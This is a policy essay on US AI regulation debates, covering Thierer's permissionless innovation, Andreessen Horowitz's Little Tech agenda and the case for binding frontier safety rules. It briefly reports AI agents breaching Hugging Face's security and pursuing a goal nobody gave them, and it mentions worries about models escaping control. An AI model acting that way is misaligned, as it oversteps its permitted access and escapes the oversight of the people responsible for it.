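Thierer applies the principle only to government. In his view, families, businesses and professions may be as cautious as they like, and he encourages companies to build in privacy and security from the start. He objects to turning every sensible norm into a legal requirement. He also denies that he aims to protect corporate profits or any particular industry.

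### What the principle allows

Thierer calls permissionless innovation an "aspirational goal" and says it is "not an absolutist position". He would let government adopt narrow rules for problems that courts, competition and voluntary standards have failed to solve, if the rules pass a strict cost-benefit test. He would also let it act in advance in some cases, such as uranium and bazookas, which governments do not let people own freely while waiting to see what happens.

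He argues that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In his view, precaution generally makes no sense when a harm is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. For the serious cases he adopts an "anti-catastrophe principle", a narrower form of precaution that applies only to the clearest worst-case scenarios. He also allows for more caution over technologies such as human cloning that could alter what it means to be human.

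Thierer does not explain what to do when a danger meets some of the conditions and fails others. If a danger had to meet all five, even his own example of uranium might not qualify, since most people who obtained it would probably never hurt anyone with it. Governments restrict it because the worst outcome is so bad. Supporters of frontier safety laws make the same argument about models that could help somebody build a biological weapon. The harm would be tangible, catastrophic and irreversible, but people disagree sharply about how probable or near it is. California's SB 53 covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", a much lower bar than "highly probable".

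Thierer also worries that precaution can itself cause disasters. He says in the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom* that the United States has "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence. He considers rules based on computing power a "war on computation" that repeats this mistake, and he doubts that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous. That doubt applies to the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

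### Technopanics

Thierer thinks the fears behind demands for restrictions are usually mistaken, and he attributes the persistence of these demands to "technopanics". He developed the term in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) and defines it as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to the arrival or use of a technology or medium.

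Part of the explanation is psychological. People pay more attention to bad news than to good, and they judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it. Plane crashes therefore frighten them more than car crashes, which kill far more people. Parents forget that their own parents worried about similar things, and critics compare the present with a past they remember as better than it was. People also tend to think a new medium will corrupt others more than themselves, and call on government to protect those others.

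Fear helps news organisations attract readers, campaigners raise money, researchers win grants and security companies sell products. Older businesses exploit public anxiety to obtain rules against newer competitors. In the R Street interview, Thierer says he suspects that some AI companies are doing this by seeking regulation that would shield them from competition.

He thinks panics cause damage even though most pass. Politicians may write lasting laws at the height of a panic, and people may neglect serious dangers because they are preoccupied with minor ones. His example is the alarm over sexual predators online, which he believes led to exaggerated suspicion of men who were simply near children.

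*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea to AI and calls 2023 and early 2024 "banner years" for technopanics. But Thierer defines a technopanic by how intensely people react, whether or not they are right. People would also react intensely to a technology that really was dangerous, and some of those who warned about it would still be after attention or money. Companies that play down a danger have interests too. The technopanic account is a good reason to check alarming claims carefully, but it doesn't establish whether they are true.

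### From narrow AI to preemption

Thierer first applied the principle to AI at length in 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, written with Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell. They compare AI with the early commercial internet and urge policymakers to be patient. They argue that many people get their picture of AI from films about killer robots, and that nobody can forecast the technology well enough to regulate it in advance.

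In the magazine article, Thierer and O'Sullivan turn the paper into ten recommendations. Government should declare permissionless innovation the general default, remove barriers to entry, rely on existing law, give insurers and competitors time to respond, and adopt "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems". They accept that a few uses may need closer control, and mention killer robots "or other existential threats" and police profiling software. At the time, they thought self-directed AI was far off, and most of their examples were narrow systems that diagnose illnesses or sort restaurant photographs. The argument for patience needs stronger support when it is applied to a general-purpose model that can help with cyberattacks.

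At a House hearing in March 2024, Thierer contrasted Europe's mandates with the Clinton administration's 1997 policy of leaving online commerce largely to the private sector (*White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). In June he proposed a "learning period moratorium" to the Joint Economic Committee (*Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, 2024). Congress would hold off on creating AI agencies, licences or liability schemes, and would override burdensome state and local rules that conflicted with national policy. Meanwhile, all 439 federal departments would review how their existing rules apply to AI. Congress could then fill any gaps with "targeted remedies".

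The moratorium goes further than the principle in one respect. Thierer usually objects to rules that apply before harm, and prefers to let the courts deal with problems as they occur. But a moratorium on liability schemes would also delay measures that apply after harm, such as Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. He can reply that existing liability law is enough, though the learning period would be partly for finding out whether it is.

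Thierer put the proposal to a House working group in April 2025, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. House Republicans proposed their ten-year ban a month later. His testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, described American developers as squeezed between European regulation (the "Brussels Effect") and state mandates (the "Sacramento Effect").

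In September 2025, two months after the Senate had removed the ban, Thierer (2025), in *AI at a Crossroads*, told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should act promptly on a national framework. His model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. According to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*, other experts at the hearing warned against displacing state law so broadly. The tax act is an imperfect precedent because it limited states' revenue, whereas blocking state safety laws may leave residents without protection if Congress has not replaced those laws.

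Thierer now wants a federal law to stop states from obstructing AI innovators, much as Cerf wanted one in 2006 to stop broadband carriers from obstructing innovators online. An R Street Institute biography from March 2026 still describes Thierer's work as rooted in permissionless innovation.

### How the principle became a slogan

By the first Trump administration, commentators were using "permissionless innovation" as a label for federal AI policy. The White House had issued ten principles for agencies that regulate AI. Agencies were to study costs and benefits before making any new rule, but also to consider fairness, transparency and safety. In The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, the lawyer Abigail Slater called the principles "a clear win for 'permissionless innovation'" over the precautionary principle. Thierer would have had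 few objections to most of them, but a reader who saw only Slater's verdict might not guess that they included safety.

Andreessen Horowitz took an early interest in the idea and invited Thierer onto the a16z podcast to discuss his book while he was still at Mercatus. In September 2025 the firm formally asked the government to adopt it. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) asks policymakers to "default to permissionless innovation until there's a clear reason not to", and to treat innovation as legal "unless clearly shown to be dangerous", which would require regulators to prove that a rule was necessary.

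McCune's wording is close to Thierer's and keeps an exception for danger. He also accepts that AI needs some new rules to close real gaps. But he leaves out the conditions under which Thierer would allow government to act in advance, and he adds that regulation should apply to the use of AI and never to its development. This matters a great deal for frontier safety because the duties to test a model for dangerous capabilities and protect its weights from theft fall on the developer before anyone uses the model. Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm could in principle cover such duties.

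They also treated extreme risk differently. Thierer and O'Sullivan blamed films for the popular fear of killer robots but listed the robots among the few things that might need control. McCune mentioned killer robots only as "dramatic speculation" that distracts from the technology as it is.

Politicians have been even less interested in the exceptions. Vance's decision to set safety aside in Paris and Trump's talk of a "hoax" are fairly far from what Thierer's book recommends, though neither man needed the book to reach his position. John Thune's openness to guardrails on frontier models is more consistent with the book.

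### Between permission and precaution

Most actual proposals neither leave a technology alone nor make its developers prove that it is safe, although talk of permission and precaution suggests that government must do one or the other. SB 53 imposes duties but lets developers release a model without approval, so someone could accept everything Thierer says about licences and still support it. The FRONTIER Act goes further, with audits and emergency powers. The licensing that some Democrats favour would require permission in the ordinary sense.

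Thierer has given two answers to this objection that do not fit together very well. In the book, he is impatient with people who treat innovation policy as adjusting dials until the setting is "just right". He thinks it is mainly a question of values and attitudes. In his view, investors and inventors need a clear signal that society accepts risk, and a government that weighs each case separately may not send one.

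He was more conciliatory in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk he published on the blog Technology Liberation Front. There he describes a "spectrum" between the two principles and says that the precautionary principle has many versions. He says most people who defend permissionless innovation mean something like "don't rush to regulate". He also admits that neither side has an agreed definition of the harm that would justify intervention. On this account, permissionless innovation means that policy should start "closer to green lights rather than red ones", which still allows many kinds of rule.

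The starting point matters when evidence is scarce, because whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose. But it does not settle how much proof a legislator should demand for a particular rule. A ban on training large models would need strong evidence, since the benefits lost could be enormous. A duty to publish a safety plan is far less burdensome, so it should pass a cost-benefit test on weaker evidence. Thierer's own insistence on such tests therefore suggests a sliding scale, with SB 53 needing less evidence than a licensing system.

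In practice, Thierer expected both camps to settle for "soft law", meaning voluntary standards, codes of conduct and agreements that government helps to negotiate. He had discussed the question with Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist much more worried about technology than he is, and found that they reached nearly the same conclusion. The White House Accord of September 2026 is soft law. Thierer predicted that defenders of both principles would distrust such arrangements for similar reasons, including doubts about whether anyone could enforce them.

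## The case for Little Tech

Andreessen Horowitz combines the case for permissionless innovation with an argument about competition. It says that safety laws tend to protect large companies from startups, which often cannot afford to comply. The argument can appeal to people who distrust Google or Meta and have no strong views on innovation.

### The July 2024 agenda

The firm's founders published their manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda*, on 5 July 2024. It defines Little Tech as "tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents", with no limit on a startup's size (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). The founders call Little Tech "our term", though others may have used it earlier.

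They argue that American power rests on technology, the economy and the armed forces, each of which strengthens the others, and that startups have always led the way in technology. From this they conclude that whatever harms startups harms the country. They also claim that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech", but do not compare policy with other threats, such as running out of money. Andrew Chen, who runs a16z's programme for new companies, said in *Inside Little Tech*, the firm's podcast from the first half of 2026, that about half of venture-backed companies fail outright. He gave a market downturn, a product designed before the AI boom and a co-founder's illness as examples of the causes, but did not mention regulation.

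Andreessen and Horowitz blame bad policy largely on regulatory capture. They argue that every dominant company was once a startup, but after it succeeds it lobbies for laws that newcomers cannot cope with. This creates a government-enforced monopoly or cartel with little reason to improve. They see the effects in high prices for housing, education and health care, and in productivity growth, which they say is lower than it was before the 1970s.

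The productivity figures are weak evidence for this. The slowdown covers the decades when Google, Amazon and Facebook grew from startups into giants, so a shortage of successful startups cannot be the whole explanation. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) wonders why low productivity became a problem only when venture capitalists started to worry about their own portfolios.

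Only one of the agenda's six complaints about government is about AI. Andreessen and Horowitz accuse regulators of using investigations and threats against blockchain companies and of starting to do the same to AI. They also complain that officials press banks to drop startups, stop large companies from buying them, favour incumbents in defence contracts, and want to tax unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of investments that the owner has not sold). The complaint about acquisitions is odd, since a startup that sells itself to Google makes Google bigger, though a defender could reply that investors fund many startups in the hope of such a sale.

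The agenda sorts politicians into those who support Little Tech, those who oppose it and those who "want to be supportive, but they have concerns". The firm promises to back the first group, oppose the second and work with the third, regardless of party or positions on other issues. Some of the firm's goals, such as more high-skilled immigration, are unpopular with many Republicans.

A firm can keep this promise and still favour one party, if that party proposes fewer rules for the companies the firm invests in. In September 2025 McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, praised the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a "clear commitment to builders". But the firm has had allies among Democrats. In The Cognitive Revolution's mid-2025 podcast *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, pointed out that Colorado's Democratic governor had supported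 the proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, which would have covered his own state's law.

### Baptists and bootleggers

A year before the agenda, Andreessen had explained why sincere people might help large companies capture regulation. He borrowed the explanation from the economist Bruce Yandle, who joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. Yandle expected to teach regulators some economics, but he found that many already knew it, and that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules.

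Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), compared this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition for a day. Regulators were content too, because a simple ban is easy to enforce. In Yandle's view, businesses often want protection from competition and new technology, and a regulation can provide that protection while the public believes the rule serves the common good. The R Street Institute adds that such an alliance need not be cynical.

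Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, set the example in Prohibition and applied it to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI companies and shut out startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to control the big banks after the financial crisis. Those banks are now much larger. McCune adds that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the act. But American banks had been merging for decades before 2010, so these facts do not show how much of the growth or how many of the closures the act caused.

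Yandle himself applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024). In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate for an agency to license AI systems. Yandle thought Altman might be sincere ("who can know?") but that licensing could also give OpenAI an advantage over later competitors. He noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also called for licences. Altman denied wanting regulatory capture, according to Fortune (2023).

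However, OpenAI has not consistently asked for strict rules. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* points out that it lobbied the European Union not to classify its GPT models as "high risk", which would have brought heavier legal duties. This counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted regulation in order to keep out competitors. But it may have thought that licensing would help it and that the European rules would not, or it may have had honest reasons for both positions.

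Andreessen also suspects that many of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to worry about AI. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objects that one of the links Andreessen offers as evidence leads to a Stanford report that found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern. McCune makes a similar charge against advocacy groups, which he says take money from unnamed "legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition".

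If a salary makes someone a bootlegger, the label fits almost everyone in the dispute, including a16z's staff. As with Thierer's technopanics, people's motives do not show whether the danger is real. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists are sometimes right and says their arguments should be judged on their merits. He argues that AI is mathematics and computer code, which has no desires and so cannot decide to kill anyone, and that predictions of catastrophe are unscientific because nobody has said what would disprove them.

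### Regulating use and not development

In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) say the firm wants government to regulate harmful use instead of model development, protect open source, and divide regulation between Washington and the states. Perault had explained the reasoning that February in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025). He calls AI development complicated algebra and thinks regulating it slows useful products without directly protecting anyone. He wants government to pursue people who use AI to do harm and, like Thierer, thinks existing law already covers most of that harm.

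Perault denies that this is an excuse for doing nothing. As a law student he spent a summer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where he saw how much work lawyers put into building a case. He wants enforcers to have more money, more staff and a better understanding of the technology. In February 2025 he was not convinced that existing law had gaps, but he thought legislators could fill any that turned up with narrow new laws.

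Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, objected that a company may not be able to undo the harm it causes. He said a powerful model might escape control before anyone outside the company used it. He compared this with research on dangerous viruses, where a fine could not remedy a pandemic that had killed millions. Perault replied that the same research helps to prevent pandemics, and that governments did not outlaw it in response to Covid. He said they should punish people who release a virus, not restrict the research.

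He admitted that he did not know how the law treats such research, and the comparison weakens his argument. American laboratories must register with the federal government before they work with the most dangerous pathogens, and they must follow security rules whether or not anything has gone wrong. Governments regulate this kind of development and still allow it, which is roughly what supporters of frontier safety laws want for AI.

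Labenz then asked about bills that let a company write its own safety plan but require the company to follow it. Perault doubted that publishing a plan would prevent many accidents. He also objected that the bills cover so few companies, which their supporters find reassuring. He said a law written for five or ten companies was "the thing we fear most", because its drafters assume that only a few companies will ever build frontier models. He wants a founder with five engineers to be able to try building one too.

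Whether that is realistic depends partly on the cost of training. Perault argued that a $100 million threshold would not exempt startups, repeating a colleague's remark that every model costs that much to build. But a team that can spend $100 million on a model is small only in headcount. Labenz said that when he asks guests to name the top AI companies, they list between three and ten.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that high training costs and the advantage of having many users do not make AI a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than several. If they are right, regulators should not take today's concentration for granted, though that would not mean five engineers could compete at the frontier.

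Perault prefers thresholds based on revenue because it shows whether a company can afford to comply. A revenue threshold would protect small companies better than one based on computing power, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers. Labenz was particularly worried about companies that keep their most capable models for internal use.

On transparency, the firm proposes "AI model facts", a short sheet of information for users. Perault's example is the date at which a model's training data ends, so that people would know not to ask it about last night's basketball game. He thinks many broader requirements violate the First Amendment, because courts are wary of laws that force companies to publish speculative or controversial statements. The sheet might well help consumers, whereas the safety plans and risk assessments that SB 53 requires let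 officials and outside experts check what a developer is doing about catastrophic risks.

Perault was more receptive to California's SB 813, a bill under which companies could choose to meet privately run standards in return for some protection from lawsuits. He liked the attempt to deal with liability but worried that startups, unlike large companies, would not be able to pay for the protection.

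### Open models and a national market

Startups often build on open-source models, which developers publish for others to download and modify. A startup can adapt one to its product without paying to train a model from scratch. McCune accuses SB 1047, the California safety bill vetoed in 2024, of "banning open source". The bill contained no explicit ban, but critics thought it would have the same effect because developers would be reluctant to publish a model if they might be liable for what strangers did with it.

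Open models also make it harder to regulate only how AI is used. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off the customers responsible. Once it publishes the model, it loses most of that control, and the government has to find whoever is misusing a copy. The firm's allies answer that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its weaknesses, which may make it safer.

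The firm wants Congress to set the rules for the national market. Perault told the Technology Policy Institute that American companies would struggle to compete with China if Texas, New York, Florida and California each had a different standard for AI products. States would keep their traditional job of policing harmful conduct within their borders, including most criminal law. They could also run "sandboxes", programmes that exempt companies from certain rules while they test new products. McCune also recommends sandboxes, and cites Arizona and Utah.

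Yandle, the economist who supplied the firm's theory of regulatory capture, is much less keen on its proposal for sandboxes because he sees a risk of capture in them. In *Reason* he grants that sandboxes have some benefits, but warns that companies could use them to learn what their competitors are developing while regulators look on. He fears that this cooperation would lead to a cartel, and thinks that ordinary rules might leave companies freer to compete.

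Perault likes policy experiments and dislikes laws that stay on the books forever whether or not they work, so Labenz suggested a safety law that would expire after three to five years. Perault compared this to making a runner carry a 20-pound backpack for the first mile of a race. He had a point about the burden, but he was now judging the experiment by that burden and giving little weight to what legislators might learn from it.

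In 2026 a16z put more emphasis on the combined burden of regulation. Perault argued in the firm's *Inside Little Tech* that legislators usually consider one new bill at a time, while a founder has to deal with every existing law at once. His California examples were SB 53, the rules on the origin of training data, and an older privacy law. His general point is reasonable, but SB 53 is a poor example because very small startups don't train models large enough for it to apply.

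### An investor speaking for startups

Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, calls the agenda "a VC wish list". He argues that each of the firm's political positions follows from its investments. It wants the crypto industry to regulate itself because it owns crypto companies, and it wants government to leave AI alone because it owns AI startups. He says it objects to Big Tech only when Big Tech competes with those companies, and is willing to sell them to Big Tech at a profit. He also points out that the firm is not libertarian, since it wants government to buy from its startups. By July 2024 the firm had put almost $50 million into political committees.

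Perault responds that the firm's interests are closer to the public's than critics assume. An Andreessen Horowitz fund lasts ten years. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if AI products boomed for a year and then caused enough harm to collapse the market, the firm would not get the returns it wants. It therefore needs products that people trust.

This gives the firm a reason to care about harms that would damage the AI business within a decade, but less reason to care about unlikely disasters. Chen says venture capitalists make nearly all their money from about one company in ten. An investor can lose only what it put into a company, while a catastrophe could do far more harm to other people, so investors can reasonably accept risks that the public would reject. Labenz also observed that most people now expect it to take less than ten years to build artificial general intelligence (AI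 that can match humans at most mental work).

Officials have complained to Perault that they would rather hear from startups than from an investor in them. He and Chen reply that founders have no time to lobby. The teams in Chen's programme typically have two or three people and may not know within three months whether they have a business. Colorado's AI law passed in 2024 and was due to take effect in June 2026, so a startup that lobbied over it might have closed before then. If nobody spoke for these companies, legislators would hear mostly from large ones.

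That explains why someone should represent startups, but it doesn't show whether a16z represents them accurately. Chen said most founders in his programme see regulation as an obstacle. He also said they are not yet "at the risk of hitting into a lot of laws". Perault recalled meetings where some policy questions meant little to the founders, although others alarmed them.

Startups do not all have the same interests either. A company that sells security testing or audits would gain customers if a law required these services. One that builds medical software on a frontier model might want proof that the model's developer had tested it. Companies like these could disagree with a16z about safety laws and still be Little Tech by a16z's definition.

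### OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

The firm also has ties to some of the largest companies in AI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noted in 2024 that the firm had invested in OpenAI and, more recently, in Elon Musk's xAI, and that Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Siegler also finds the name "Little Tech" belittling to the startups it is supposed to help.

Perault says that a16z does not focus on the health of large companies, and that it is "beside the point" if their interests sometimes overlap with those of startups. But the overlap matters in debates over frontier safety laws, because a rule against regulating development would spare OpenAI and xAI duties that most startups do not have. The firm's stake in OpenAI, however, complicates the accusation of self-interest. If safety laws did protect OpenAI from competitors, a16z would lose some of that benefit by opposing them.

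On 1 November 2024 the firm published a joint statement with Microsoft. In *AI for Startups*, Horowitz, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote that Little Tech and Big Tech could work together on public policy. The four signatories were Andreessen, Horowitz, Brad Smith and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft posted the same statement on its own site as *AI for startups* (2024).

They asked government to focus regulation on how people apply and misuse AI, and to adopt a rule only if its benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of bureaucracy to startups. They wanted developers to be free to choose between open and proprietary models, and government to release more public data. They also claimed a "right to learn", under which copyright law would not stop companies from training AI on published works. Such a right would help Microsoft at least as much as it would help a startup.

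Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* called Microsoft's support for open-source AI surprising, given its close relationship with OpenAI, which keeps its models closed. Smith's signature was also surprising because he had called for licences in 2023, which made him one of the possible bootleggers in Yandle's account.

Horowitz and colleagues address the apparent conflict by saying that the two firms "might not agree on everything" but both want startups to succeed. Microsoft would provide computing infrastructure that only a company of its size could afford, and startups would build on it. A startup would then be partly Microsoft's customer, whereas the agenda describes incumbents as trying to suppress their challengers.

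The statement can be read as a success for a16z, which got a large company to accept its position on regulating use. It also weakens the firm's claim that safety laws mainly serve incumbents, since one of the largest incumbents joined a16z in opposing rules on development.

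## The case for binding rules on frontier developers

Supporters of frontier safety law want the rules on development that a16z and Microsoft oppose. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, the first such bill to cause a national fight. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reports that the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model known at the time. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that these models would not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut them down in an emergency. Wiener said he would prefer "one strong federal law" but did not expect Congress to pass one. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Wiener wrote the milder SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly,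 sponsored a similar law, the RAISE Act.

### Why supporters want duties before harm

Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047 on his blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that government can deal with the worst dangers by regulating how people use AI. He asks whether al-Qaeda would comply with California's regulations. People who want to build a biological weapon are the least likely to fear a lawsuit, whereas a developer can be found, has assets to lose, and can test the model before anyone else has it.

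Supporters also object that most of the people whom AI puts at risk never agreed to that risk. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California co-sponsored SB 1047, told Lovely that the people deciding how safe AI should be could "fit in a minivan". In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Refusing to use a chatbot will not protect people from a pandemic that somebody else started with its help.

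The likelihood of such harms is harder to establish. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, endorsed SB 1047 in a letter with two other AI researchers and a scholar of internet law. They wrote that the risks "could emerge within years, rather than decades" and were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety tests. This is expert judgement, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

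A large enough harm can justify precautions even if it is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 billion in damage is an expected loss of $500 million, so a duty that removed the risk would be worth up to that much. But this assumes the duty works, and in 2024 supporters of regulation disagreed about whether it would.

Anthropic would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It asked Wiener to drop what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" and let developers write their own safety plans. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan fell short of good practice in a way that materially contributed to it. Wiener liked most of its suggestions but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic eventually supported the amended bill.

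Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he has mixed feelings about the bill. He had worried that legislators would require the wrong things, as Anthropic had done in its own safety rules. Requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 per cent of the effort, while the rules left out large risks. The company therefore supported transparency laws first, so that legislators could learn what to target. Amodei now thinks they know enough. He cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and wants government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft.

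### Competition and broken promises

A company that spends an extra three months on tests may lose customers to one that does not. Its executives may want to be careful and still decide against the delay. Jack Clark, who then ran Anthropic's policy work, told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours".

Amodei believes competition can also make companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often take an interest in the same practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works best for whichever company is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

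CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports Amodei's argument in June 2025 that the leading developers published safety information voluntarily, but might have less reason to do so as their models became more powerful. The law might then have to require them to continue.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Safety advocates can use this example to argue for binding rules. If a company founded by people worried about AI safety would not keep such a promise alone, others probably won't either.

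The episode is weaker evidence that a law would have lasted. President Biden's reporting rule was binding, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to remove, though Congress can repeal one. Supporters of binding rules are also choosing to give up some flexibility, because a company can revise its own policy at any time, while legislators would struggle to correct a badly written safety duty.

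Competitors who voluntarily agree to slow down may also breach antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that the public is in danger if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments.

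### The companies' appeals in 2026

OpenAI changed its position more than Anthropic did. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. A year later OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making anyone safer. By August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it was asking California to add a requirement to SB 53 that developers notify any organisation whose security their models had breached during development or testing. OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face's security in July.

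On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments and compulsory incident reports, all confined to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said recent advances in AI had changed the company's mind. He hoped states would adopt similar laws that Congress could then copy, an approach he called "reverse federalism".

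OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

On 12 September, Amodei published his call to slow down. He thought that proposals to pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He had since changed his mind because AI was helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

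Amodei asked developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with almost the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreement with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Trump refused, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

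On 30 November Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. According to InfoCom, these include compulsory tests by government or approved outsiders, power to stop training as well as release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, and had already postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. These steps involve some sacrifice for the company, but its voluntary wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

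Opponents often reply that American restraint would help China. Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China to give American companies enough of a lead to be careful. If those controls failed, he would find it harder to argue for slowing down.

### Six different programmes

These proposals place very different burdens on developers, and their supporters often disagree with each other, though opponents sometimes treat the proposals as a single attempt to stop AI.

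| Measure | What it would mean for a developer | Some of its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish safety plans and test results; report incidents | Wiener, Bores, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Outside audits | Let independent experts check its claims | Anthropic, OpenAI, Obernolte, Trahan |
| Liability | Pay for harm that it wrongfully causes | Anthropic, Trahan |
| Power to block | Stop if government finds the risk unacceptable | Anthropic; Obernolte and Trahan in emergencies |
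| Licensing | Get permission before it goes ahead | Some Democrats in Congress |
| Pause or ban | Stop advanced development | Sanders, Casar |

Audits have become the easiest binding rule to agree on. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes the California Democrat Sam Liccardo as saying that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have auditors visit every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

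Anthropic wants to keep existing liability law alongside any new duties. A developer that obeyed every safety rule could still have to pay damages if its carelessness hurt somebody. This is a real concession, because a company would find regulation more attractive if compliance protected it from lawsuits.

The power to block a release comes closest to licensing. Anthropic's proposed law, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let government stop a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control or automated AI research. Amodei compares this with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies a new type of airliner before anyone may fly passengers in it. That is permission in the ordinary sense, so someone who opposes licences for AI could fairly object to Amodei's approach on the same grounds.

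The law would apply only to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The spending test would cover rich laboratories that a revenue threshold alone would miss.

Other safety advocates think these measures would fail. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says Amodei's waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. Regulators would be approving models they did not understand. If that is right, an audit could do harm by giving people false confidence, and a ban would be the more consistent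 policy. Amodei rejects a ban because he believes companies can build AI safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

### The donor network

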